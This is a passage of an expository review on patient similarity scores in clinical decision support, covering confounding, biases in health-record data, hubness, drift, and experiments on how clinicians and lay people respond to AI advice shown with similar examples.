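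The percentages are harder to trust because the method counted follow-up readings from different dates depending on whether a patient's blood pressure drugs had changed. The next reading counted if the drugs hadn't changed, even if it came a day later, but only readings from day 14 onwards counted if they had. A worried doctor might ask a patient back within three days, and a high reading at that visit would count against leaving the drugs alone but never against changing them. A researcher who had first described the comparison as a randomised trial would have used the same dates for both groups.

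The lack of dose data probably had the opposite effect. A patient whose doctor doubled the dose counted as unchanged, which would make leaving treatment unchanged look more effective than it is.

The third detail concerns repeat visits. When the researchers tested the system on a past visit, they removed that visit from the database but not the same patient's other visits. There were more than four decision points per patient for high blood pressure and about seven for diabetes, so some of the "similar patients" may have been the same patient on another day. Repeat visits by one patient also provide less information than the same number of visits by different patients, but the researchers' chi-squared test treats every visit as independent. Some of the differences it found significant might not be significant in a test that accounted for repeat visits.

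The advice varied from patient to patient. For one person over 60 who was taking lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, two options did significantly better than no change: adding amlodipine or adding a thiazide diuretic. For another person over 60 on the same drug, only adding hydrochlorothiazide, a thiazide, did significantly better. Ng and colleagues present this difference as personalisation, and it may be. But amlodipine could also have missed significance for the second person because fewer of their matches had taken it, which would not be evidence of how that person would respond to it.

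In a pilot study, family doctors at the clinics used the blood pressure and diabetes versions during visits. A diagram showed each treatment as a band, which was thicker if more similar patients had received it. Green marked treatments with better control than no change, red marked those with worse control, and darker shades marked significant differences. The researchers report that the doctors understood the diagram accurately, but not whether any doctor changed a prescription because of it or whether any patient did better. They call for a prospective evaluation.

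### Projected gains for a whole population

Tang, Miller and colleagues (2021) extended this approach in *Precision population analytics*, using data on about 2.5 million patients to study the same three conditions. They used a stricter definition of "better", comparing the treatment the doctor had chosen with the alternatives that similar patients had received. According to Ng and colleagues, who worked on both studies, at least one alternative had a significantly higher rate of control at most decision points.

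*Precision Population Analytics*, a summary from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), explains that the reports calculate how well the organisation could do if every patient received the best option. The gains are therefore projections, made without changing any patient's treatment.

Such projections tend to be too high even without confounding, because the best observed result among many options is usually inflated by chance. Suppose that ten treatments each control blood pressure in exactly half of patients, and 50 similar patients have taken each one. The highest observed rate would average about 61%, an apparent gain of 11 points due entirely to chance. Requiring a statistically significant difference reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the best option in one set of patients and measuring its success rate in another.

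### A Dutch test with two measures of success

Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf (2024), in *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records*, tried the Massachusetts method on 11,490 people with type 2 diabetes in the Netherlands. They ran the analysis twice, once with HbA1c as the outcome and once with fasting glucose (blood sugar before eating). The table shows some of the results across all patients, before any matching by similarity.

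| What the doctor did | Controlled, by HbA1c | Controlled, by fasting glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 44.2% of 5,747 | 23.3% of 16,480 |
| Started metformin in an untreated patient | 57.6% of 370 | 17.2% of 639 |
| Gave an untreated patient lifestyle advice | 64.3% of 98 | 31.8% of 638 |
| Added lifestyle advice to metformin | 64.8% of 324 | 9.6% of 612 |

Starting metformin had better results than changing nothing when judged by HbA1c, but worse results when judged by fasting glucose. Adding lifestyle advice to metformin had the best result in the table by HbA1c and the worst by fasting glucose, though advice about diet and exercise is unlikely to have raised anyone's blood sugar. Pinho and colleagues can't fully explain the difference between the two measures. They suggest that the limit for fasting glucose may be stricter, which would explain why the results in that column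 are lower but not why the order of the treatments changes. They conclude that doctors would have to agree on one definition of control before using such a tool.

The second and third rows seem to be a real-life case of the drug A and drug B example. Measured by fasting glucose, advice alone succeeded almost twice as often as metformin. Dutch guidelines recommend trying lifestyle changes first and prescribing a drug when these aren't enough, so the patients who started metformin were probably harder to treat from the beginning. A doctor who relied only on the success rates in the table would withhold metformin from people who need it.

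Matching by similarity is supposed to correct this, but the Dutch data had too few patients. With HbA1c as the outcome, only ten groups with the same current treatment and guideline characteristics had more than 200 decision points, the researchers' minimum. In Massachusetts, the 75 largest diabetes groups all exceeded that minimum. Most of the differences between treatments in the Dutch examples were not significant, and the researchers estimate that they would need at least ten times as much data. When they used nearest neighbours to predict HbA1c control, training the distance on outcomes raised the F1 score only from 0.606 to 0.613.

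The guideline criteria in the study covered only age, weight and how long the patient had had diabetes. The researchers asked a family doctor what else affected the choice of treatment, and the doctor named mobility and state of mind, because someone who can't exercise or is going through a crisis may need drugs sooner. This step is worth copying because asking doctors about their reasons is an easy way to find confounders that a search of the data would miss. Finding these factors in the records was harder. The researchers made their own list of codes for poor mobility, from knee pain to asthma, and admit that it was subjective.

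The study used only old records, so it didn't affect anyone's treatment. Pinho and colleagues say the method is not yet realistic for supporting decisions in Dutch clinics.

### Epic's Best Care Choices

Best Care Choices, an Epic tool, draws on the large number of patients in the Cosmos database. Epic's *'Best Care' Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot for high blood pressure, first in a separate web portal and later inside the patient's record. Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data* gives the example of Charlie, an imaginary patient newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. The software would find people who resemble him in age, other diseases and past treatments, then show his doctor which drugs they took, whether their blood pressure fell, and by how much.

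Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) still listed the tool as a future feature, and gave choosing a drug and deciding whether to operate as examples of its uses. WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer* said doctors in Indiana would be among the first to try it. Epic now describes the tool as part of a set of features that the company has recently released or is still developing. Epic's page doesn't list the conditions that the tool covers, and high blood pressure is the only one that any of these accounts names.

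Epic's descriptions of the tool make two different claims. Epic currently says that it shows how similar patients responded to treatments, which is a statement about the past. In 2023, Epic said that it would show "what's worked best for similar patients", which is a claim about cause and effect. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president quoted by WisBusiness, went further and imagined looking at which drug led to the fewest strokes and heart attacks among "patients just like you" and then perhaps choosing that one. His reasoning follows the three-line argument from the start of this section and omits the same premise.

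Epic's own researchers are more careful. Epic Research's *once daily antihypertensive dosing associated with better blood pressure control* used Cosmos to compare people who took a blood pressure drug once a day with people who took it more often. It warns that unmeasured factors may have influenced which patients received several doses a day, and that a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. Both warnings also apply to a table of drugs for Charlie. Epic's public descriptions don't say whether doctors who use Best Care Choices see similar warnings, or whether the software adjusts for the reasons behind past prescriptions.

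Cosmos holds much of the information that such an adjustment would need. The 2023 overview lists diagnoses, test results, drugs, blood pressure, smoking and measures of how deprived a patient's neighbourhood is. It doesn't list the text of doctors' notes, where a doctor would usually write down why they chose one drug over another.

None of these accounts reports an evaluation of whether Best Care Choices leads to better prescriptions or healthier patients, and there doesn't seem to be a published one.

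### "Doctors already do this"

Defenders of these tools reply that doctors already choose treatments by remembering similar patients, which is no better. Ng and colleagues argue that one doctor sees too few patients for this to work well. Lindemann told the Wisconsin audience that every doctor could now learn from the decisions of every doctor before them. A computer also doesn't leave out the patients who did badly, or give extra weight to a dramatic case from last month.

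This is a fair point about luck and memory, but it doesn't answer the objection about confounding. A doctor who remembers ten patients on A and ten on B has a small sample, but usually remembers which of them were seriously ill and why each got the drug. The database has far more patients but may record none of those reasons. In the example of 100 patients, a doctor who had treated them all would know that most of those on A were severe cases and could allow for it, while the software would show only the 32% and 18%.

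The argument that a large database will contain enough similar patients is also weakest for the patients who most need help. When Ng and colleagues grouped the decision points for high blood pressure by current drugs and key characteristics, they got 32,656 groups, and 70% of these had fewer than five decision points. The ten largest groups, mostly people on one common drug or none, held 40% of all decision points. A patient with an unusual combination of drugs and diseases may therefore have few close matches even in a database of 2.5 million people.

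For those common patients, doctors can rely on trials rather than memory. Ng and colleagues object that trials rarely compare drugs directly and exclude many real patients. Both objections are often justified, but high blood pressure is a poor example. ALLHAT, a large trial published in 2002, randomly assigned more than 33,000 people to start on lisinopril, amlodipine or the thiazide chlorthalidone, and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Past records could still help with patients the trial excluded, or with choosing a second drug, but they should carry much less weight than the trial where the two disagree.

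Choosing a treatment from similar patients' outcomes is easiest to defend when there are no trials and the doctor has to decide anyway, as with the girl with lupus. Even in her case, the search couldn't show whether the anticoagulant would help her.

The practical question is whether doctors treat people better when they have a table of similar patients as well as guidelines and experience. A randomised trial could answer this without solving the problem of confounding in the database, because it would compare patients whose doctors saw the table with patients whose doctors didn't. Such trials are feasible. *Clinical Decision Support and Cardiometabolic Medication Adherence* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a different kind of software, which didn't use similar patients, in people with high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal cholesterol. The trial enrolled 5,421 patients over six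 months, about half in the software group and half in the usual care group.

A trial of a similarity tool in the same three conditions could randomize whole clinics rather than individual patients, since a doctor may apply what one patient's table showed to the next patient. Researchers could record how often the table changed a prescription, then follow the patients for side effects and strokes as well as blood pressure.

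## Why a high score can be wrong for a patient

A high score means only that two records look alike under one formula, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with the patients' health. The patients selected as similar are therefore often poor matches. Even when they are well chosen, confounding by indication can bias a comparison between treatments.

### Matching the care instead of the patient

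A test result is in a patient's record only because somebody ordered the test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how test orders relate to survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, patients who had the test differed significantly from those who didn't in their odds of being alive three years later, regardless of the result. The study also compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last such test) predicted survival. Results, timing or both improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

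A similarity score that used the results of white blood cell tests but not their timing would match patients tested at 4 am with much healthier people, because doctors rarely test people at that hour unless they are worried about them. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

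Scores that include the orders themselves can also make patients look similar because their clinic orders the same tests for everyone. Suppose a clinic gives every new patient a heart tracing, a thyroid test and a vitamin D test. Two of its patients have records containing only these tests and one diagnosis each, heart failure for the first and asthma for the second. They share three of the five items found in either record, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. A heart failure patient at another clinic, whose record contains only that diagnosis and a chest X-ray, scores just 0.2 with the first patient despite having the same diagnosis.

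Missing results can also make two patients look similar. Software often stores a missing result as an impossible value, such as −1. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows that this value records the decision not to test. Two patients without a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is, would have the same stored value and match perfectly on lactate, even if one was healthy and the other had undetected sepsis. When most results are missing from both records, most of their similarity comes from the missing results.

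Studies of clustering, which groups patients using the same kinds of distance, provide evidence that patients can look similar because of how they use care. *Leveraging Pre-trained and Transformer-derived Embeddings from EHRs to Characterize Heterogeneity* (2024) describes three clusters of patients with Alzheimer's disease and related conditions, based on embeddings of their diagnosis codes. One cluster of 4,350 patients stood out mainly for having fewer different codes, apparently because these patients had little contact with the health system apart from neurology visits. *Profiling Patients with Chronic Ulcers Using K-Means Clustering*, a study of Romanian hospital patients, warns that its clusters mainly reflect how much care people used, not distinct clinical types.

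In *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, a review of clustering in health data published in December, Long (2026) identifies this as a general problem with insurance claims and EHRs. Clusters can reflect data provenance (where the data came from and how people recorded them) instead of real differences between patients. They are also hard to check because there is usually no definitive outcome to compare them with. Long, who works for the health data company IQVIA, proposes a five-layer framework for validating clusters and a reporting standard called CREST (Clustering Reporting and Evaluation Standard), which he or she describes as an initial scaffold. Better reporting would help readers notice a provenance problem, but it wouldn't correct the calculated distances between patients.

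Testing how well a similarity score predicts outcomes may not reveal that it matches patients by their patterns of care, because those patterns also predict outcomes. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025), readmission rates ranged from 8.7% to 20.7% depending on which types of data a patient's record contained, excluding one group of five patients who were all readmitted. A score that matched patients only on the types of data in their records would therefore predict readmission with some success.

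Nobody can detect this failure from the score alone. A better check is to test whether a classifier can tell from an embedding where the patient was treated. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) ran this test on brain scans and found, in one comparison of two sites, that a classifier identified the site every time but the diagnosis only 61% of the time. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found a similar pattern in images of tissue samples and concluded that methods based only on distances are likely to fail across hospitals. Both studies used images, but a hospital could run the same test on embeddings of its records.

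One remedy for missing data is to drop patients with incomplete records, as Lee's team did with 41% of intensive-care stays. This tends to leave the sickest patients, so a healthy index patient would have few neighbours left. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with drug orders.

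Filling in missing values also requires care. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) compared two replacements for a missing value, the average for all patients and the average for the patient's own group. Overall accuracy was similar, but which ethnic group's high-risk patients the model missed more often depended on the method.

Shahin and colleagues show mathematically that giving every patient the same test removes this problem, because whether a patient has a result no longer depends on a doctor's suspicion. The Norwegian back-surgery registry comes close to this by giving patients the same questionnaires before surgery. Few hospitals could run hundreds of blood tests on every patient.

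### Patients from small groups

Suppose that 5 of the 100 nearest neighbours of the woman with lupus also have lupus. If the risk of dying within a year is 30% for patients with lupus and 10% for the other 95, the tool will report about 11%, roughly a third of her true risk. All 100 neighbours could still have high scores, because lupus may be only one of dozens of items the score compares.

The doctor could look only at the five patients with lupus, but there is a 17% chance that all five survived, in which case the estimated risk would be zero. A larger database helps only if it contains more people with lupus and the software gives them priority.

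The software can easily detect this failure by counting how many neighbours belong to the group if the records identify it, but detection is much harder when the score leaves the group out. Joakimsen and colleagues checked whether their Norwegian tool found equally close matches for different groups of patients. Native and non-native speakers of Norwegian had similar distances to their neighbours, but the 22 items did not include language, so a non-native speaker's close neighbours could all be native speakers. The registry also leaves out patients who can't give consent because of a language barrier.

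The tool's prediction model uses the same 22 items, and it underestimated how much non-native speakers improved after surgery. For a narrowed spinal canal, its average error was 4.3 points on the 100-point disability scale, compared with 0.3 points in the other direction for native speakers. For a slipped disc, the errors were 1.9 and 1.3 points, again in opposite directions. The researchers call the model fair because these errors are smaller than the questionnaire's measurement error of around 6 points. That standard is generous, because measurement error in individual answers mostly averages out across a group, while a consistent bias doesn't. The study doesn't report whether the neighbours' outcomes were misleading in the same way, but they probably were, because the neighbours were matched on the same items.

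Most published audits of subgroups test prediction models, not similarity tools. They still show how much accuracy can vary among patients with the same kind of record:

- *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients. Its AUROC was 0.897 overall, 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over. Some of that drop is to be expected, because age helps to rank a mixed group but is little help among people who are all over 80. Predicted and observed risks also differed by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points for those whose race was "other or unknown".
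- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites a study of models that predict childhood asthma. Their error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others, so thin records probably explain part of the gap.
- *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* tested an Epic model for end-of-life planning. Among cancer patients in hospital, it missed more of the Hispanic patients who had the outcome, and its predicted risks were less accurate for Hispanic patients, although the outcome was about as common in that group.

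An audit may find no disparity because it included too few patients. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audit methods using artificial data, points out that the result looks the same whether a disparity is absent or the group was too small to reveal it. In the published audit of *MOTOR* (2023), an EHR foundation model, the model ranked white patients' risks better than an older method by 0.062 on a scale similar to AUROC, with a 95% interval from 0.054 to 0.070. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients it did worse by 0.022, but the interval ran from −0.209 to 0.171, so it could have been much worse or much better than the older method. Readers can't spot such cases without the interval, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of 87 reports, found that only 44% gave any measure of uncertainty for their subgroup results.

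Researchers have tested adding data from other hospitals' patients as a remedy. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, found no significant relationship between how similar the added patients were to the hospital's own and how they affected accuracy for a subgroup. A hospital would have to add the data and measure the effect on each group.

### When the nearest patient is far away

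When there are many items, the curse of dimensionality, described earlier, makes it hard to choose a distance limit that would stop software from returning neighbours who aren't much like the index patient.

The Euclidean distance between two patients depends on the sum of their squared differences on every item. With two items, some patients happen to match closely on both, but with 1,000, everyone matches well on some and badly on others, so the totals come out nearly the same. The table shows approximate distances for a typical patient in a database of 10,000, assuming standardised, unrelated items that follow a bell curve.

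| Items compared | Average distance to other patients | Distance to the nearest patient | Nearest as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 41.5 | 93% |

With 1,000 items, the most similar patient is only 7% closer than the average patient. The gap is larger in real records because many items overlap. A patient's weight and body mass index, for example, count as little more than one item. But some studies use thousands of items. The review by Sharafoddini and colleagues includes one with 8,500 predictors for 15,038 people and another with 2,388 predictors for 3,946 people.

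### Patients who are everyone's neighbour

In these conditions, a few patients can appear in a great many lists of neighbours. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, call such records hubs, and those that appear in few or no lists antihubs. Hubs tend to be close to the average on most items, so they are slightly closer than other patients to everyone else. When all the distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to put them on many lists.

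With the 100 items in the table, a patient closer to the average than 99% of the others is typically at a distance of 13.0 from other patients, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary patient. If the software finds 50 neighbours for everyone, this small difference puts the patient in roughly 450 lists, when the average is 50. If the patient died, the death would count in about 450 predictions. Patients with unusual combinations of diseases, like the woman with lupus, are likely to be antihubs, so their outcomes rarely inform anyone else's care.

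Researchers first noticed hubs in music recommendation, where certain songs kept appearing in playlists. *A computational study on outliers in world music* listed the 60 nearest neighbours of each of 8,200 recordings. Of those recordings, 129 appeared in more than 1,000 lists each, and 3,332 (41%) appeared in none. There don't seem to be published counts for patient similarity tools.

Unlike most of the failures in this section, hubness can be detected from the scores alone. Developers can find every patient's nearest neighbours in the database and count how often each patient appears among them. The usual summary is the skewness of these counts, which is near zero when they are symmetric around the average and high when a few patients appear very often.

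There are also remedies that work, at least outside medicine. One divides the distance between two patients by a measure of how close each is to their own neighbours:

$$d'(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}}$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its nearest neighbours, and $\mu_y$ is the same for $y$. Suppose an index patient with an average of 12 is at a distance of 11 from both a hub and an ordinary patient. The hub's average is 9 and the ordinary patient's is 12. The new distances are 1.06 to the hub and 0.92 to the ordinary patient, who is now the closer match. Feldbauer and Flexer tested methods of this kind on 50 datasets from many fields. The methods consistently reduced hubness and made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate.

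A simpler remedy is to scale every record's vector to the same length. In one simulation in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), this cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. Cosine similarity has the same effect because it doesn't depend on vector length, but it can also fail to reflect differences in severity.

These methods can't help when even the closest patients on record differ too much from the current patient. To handle such cases, a tool needs firm limits on who counts as a match, and it must return fewer patients when too few qualify. The Norwegian tool's limits on age, sex and disability left 3% of test cases with fewer than 50 matches. For those patients, a shorter list is more useful than a full list of poor matches.

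### What 0.9 means

The meaning of a score of 0.9 depends on the measure used. In earlier examples, the same pair of diseases, hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy, scored 0.80 on the Lin measure, 0.75 on Wu-Palmer and 0.6 on the share of ICD categories in common.

The range of scores also depends on the method. When patients are compared on 100 unrelated items, the cosine between two random patients is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, and the best match among 10,000 patients would score only about 0.36. An embedding model might give almost every pair a score above 0.8. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second and kept a cut-off of 0.3 would accept almost every patient as similar.

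The formula for converting distances into scores is another arbitrary choice. Two common formulas are $1/(1+d)$ and $e^{-d}$. A distance of 1 becomes 0.50 under the first and 0.37 under the second, and a distance of 3 becomes 0.25 and 0.05. Both formulas rank the neighbours in the same order, but a doctor would probably view a match of 0.25 very differently from one of 0.05.

A doctor can't work out the scale from a single score. The software could show how unusual the score is, for example that only one in 1,000 random pairs of patients is this similar. Phenomizer's p-values do something like this for diseases, with the mixed results described earlier. But even a reliable percentile would only show that a match is rare, which doesn't mean it is close enough for a medical decision. A better ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate risk estimates, as Kim and Dubin's first simulation showed.

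### Scores trained on costs and past decisions

When the training target is a decision or a cost, a learned score can reproduce the unfairness in it. The best-known example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used the predicted cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

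That program predicted costs rather than finding similar patients, but a distance measure trained to predict costs would have the same problem. It would match a Black patient with healthier white patients whose care had cost the same, and their outcomes would make the Black patient's prognosis look better than it was.

The similarity scores would look normal, because the method would be doing what its developers had trained it to do. To find the problem, researchers have to compare the neighbours on another measure of illness, such as the number of chronic diseases. In Obermeyer's study, changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%.

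Scores with no training target can inherit bias from the records. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) traces some of this bias to clinicians' unconscious biases and some to the tools that process the data. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, cites at least 13 widely used clinical algorithms with adjustments for race that harmed patients. One of them estimates kidney function, and a version common in the United States until 2021 raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. A Black patient could therefore have a recorded value of 58 when a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with identical blood tests had a value of 50. The score would then match the Black patient with people whose kidneys were healthier. This error is easy to fix because software can recalculate both values from the original blood tests.

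### Other hospitals and later years

American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. The usual code for unspecified heart failure changed from 428.0 to I50.9, so a program that counts exact matches would find no match between the codes of a patient diagnosed that September and one diagnosed a month later. Differences in coding between hospitals can have a similar effect. Hegselmann and colleagues name local coding habits and fixed vocabularies as the two main obstacles to using code-based foundation models elsewhere. Embeddings made from written descriptions are a partial remedy, since they did better than the foundation model on British data in the same study.

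Even patients with identical codes can have different risks at different hospitals. Shahin and colleagues give an invented example in which 30% of patients at one hospital have sepsis, compared with 70% at another. At both hospitals, an embedding sorts patients into high and low risk of sepsis and is right 90% of the time. Sepsis kills 80% of those who have it, and 20% of the other patients die. In the high-risk group, 79% of patients at the first hospital have sepsis, compared with 95% at the second. The death rates in that group are therefore about 68% and 77%, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. A doctor at the first hospital who relied on "identical" patients from the second would overestimate the risk of death, even though sepsis is equally deadly at both.

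The same figures would appear if the embedding were always right and the second hospital gave worse care. Shahin and colleagues prove that no analysis of these records can distinguish the two explanations, however many patients there are. One way to distinguish them is to give every patient the same test at every hospital, but only if the test measures everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome.

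Similar problems arise over time at a single hospital. The Norwegian registry data run from 2007 to 2023, and the tool does not limit the year of surgery, so some neighbours may have had their operations more than 15 years ago. Keeping only recent patients would avoid outdated results but leave fewer matches.

Staff can detect some of these changes by monitoring the scores. When a hospital adopts new codes, for example, new patients will be unusually far from their nearest neighbours. But if a new drug halves the death rate of a disease, newly diagnosed patients will look like earlier ones, and the distances won't change. Staff would find the error only by comparing predictions with recent outcomes. Such checks seem to be rare. Only seven of the 87 reports in the review of bias in diagnostic models described monitoring fairness over time or after a model went into use.

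Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, points out that clinicians can't see the neighbours in most EHR foundation models, so they can't tell how many there are or remove unsuitable ones. Zheng proposes displaying each patient's group of neighbours and using it to detect when a model has become outdated, but presents this as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

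### Advice that changes later records

A successful tool can also make its own database misleading. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 30% risk of dying in hospital with ordinary care and 15% with close monitoring. The tool reports 30%, so doctors monitor these patients closely, and their death rate falls to 15%. A few years later, most of the similar patients in the database have been closely monitored, and the tool reports 15%. If doctors take this to mean that monitoring is unnecessary and stop, the risk goes back to 30%.

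A tool's advice about treatments can reduce the evidence available to correct that advice. If the tool indicates that drug A works better than drug B, doctors will prescribe B less often. Eventually the database will have few recent patients on B, so it won't show whether better care has made B the safer choice. If the original comparison was wrong because of confounding, the new records will do little to correct it.

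Nobody seems to have measured this in a patient similarity tool, but other changes in practice have clearly altered medical records. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which new depression diagnoses rose greatly after clinics were paid to screen patients for it. A patient diagnosed under that scheme might have a much milder illness than one diagnosed before it, even though both have the same code.

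Feedback doesn't show up in similarity scores, because old and new patients can look exactly alike before treatment. To detect it, a hospital would need to record when doctors saw the tool's results and what they did next. It could also keep some clinics without the tool, to continue to see how patients fare when nobody follows its advice. The randomised trial of clinics proposed in the previous section would include such a group, but only until the trial ended.

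## What clinicians do when shown similar patients

Showing doctors the past patients behind a prediction should help them catch many of the errors described so far before they do harm. Suppose a tool predicts that the woman with lupus will do well on the new heart drug. Her cardiologist could look through those patients, see that they all had healthy kidneys, and ignore the prediction. But the cardiologist might instead notice only that they were her age, had her heart disease and did well, and become more confident in a wrong prediction.

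Researchers have tested which of these happens by deliberately including wrong advice in experiments. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used photographs rather than medical records, and much of it comes from people without medical training. Such people can see whether two moles look alike, but they would need training to notice that two patients with the same diagnoses have different kidney function, and that the difference matters for a particular drug.

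### Similar photographs and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on diagnosing skin diseases from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system offered a diagnosis for each one, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone answered twice for each photograph. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first.

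Each person also saw one of four displays, assigned at random. The simplest showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others also included either a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, three similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
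|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, adding similar photographs made correct advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful on average, but these differences were well within the margin of error. Only the written explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. So the photographs didn't protect lay people from the AI's mistakes, but it is less certain that they made the mistakes more convincing.

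The overall gains depend on how often the AI is right. With similar photographs, people gained 10.9 points from a correct diagnosis and lost 17.0 from a wrong one. This AI was right 83% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a worse one, it would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for the gains to outweigh the losses.

Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, similar photographs with high ratings helped lay people no more than those with low ratings. These participants may not have been checking how well the photographs supported the diagnosis.

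### Physicians on a harder task

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. They saw a photograph with no information about the patient and typed their three most likely diagnoses, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Working alone, the physicians put the correct disease first for 11.5% of photographs and included it among their three answers for 16.1%. AI advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The gains with each display, after adjusting for differences between the physicians, were:

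| Display | Correct disease first | Correct disease among three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the AI's diagnosis. This is true of their average accuracy on first answers, but only about 38 physicians saw each display, so the result could be due to chance. The 95% interval for similar photographs, compared with the diagnosis alone, runs from 18 points worse to 8 points better.

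When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy was about the same with every display. Those who saw similar photographs did about 4 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis, but that difference is too small to mean much in groups of this size. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protects physicians from bad advice because they check an explanation against what they already know.

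The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each physician saw two or three wrong diagnoses. At a success rate of 11.5%, most would have had no correct answer of their own for the AI to change in those cases.

The physicians also seem to have discounted a lot of good advice. The AI was right 79% of the time, but physicians using it put the correct disease first for only about 33% of photographs and included it among their three answers for about 60%. Many apparently listed the AI's suggestion second or third. A physician who treats all advice this cautiously will also resist wrong advice, without being any better at recognising it.

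The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that they were more often "deferential" than physicians were. Participants counted as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Because the task was hard, this also includes people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but gave another wrong one. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much dermatology each group knew, not how readily they deferred.

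### Photographs that could only agree

In both experiments, the software chose similar photographs only from those whose label matched the AI's diagnosis. Suppose the AI mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, and eight of the ten most similar photographs on file also show harmless moles. A doctor who saw all ten would have good reason to doubt the AI, but this software would show three photographs of melanoma instead.

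The photographs therefore seemed to support the AI's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. They could still raise doubts if they looked nothing like the patient's skin, but they could not show that similar-looking cases had received a different diagnosis. These results apply to examples chosen to justify an answer, and may not apply to an ordinary list of nearest neighbours. For example, the tool described earlier that lists ten similar patients uses a coloured light to show each one's outcome, whether or not it agrees with a prediction.

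### Two studies with opposite results

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed people examples that could disagree with the AI. The 26 participants, mostly engineers, data scientists and researchers, worked on non-medical tasks. Half predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

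Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI that got ten right and six wrong. For eight of the cases, the display highlighted the features that had most influenced the AI. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar examples from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Participants explained their thinking aloud as they went.

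| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with highlighted features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

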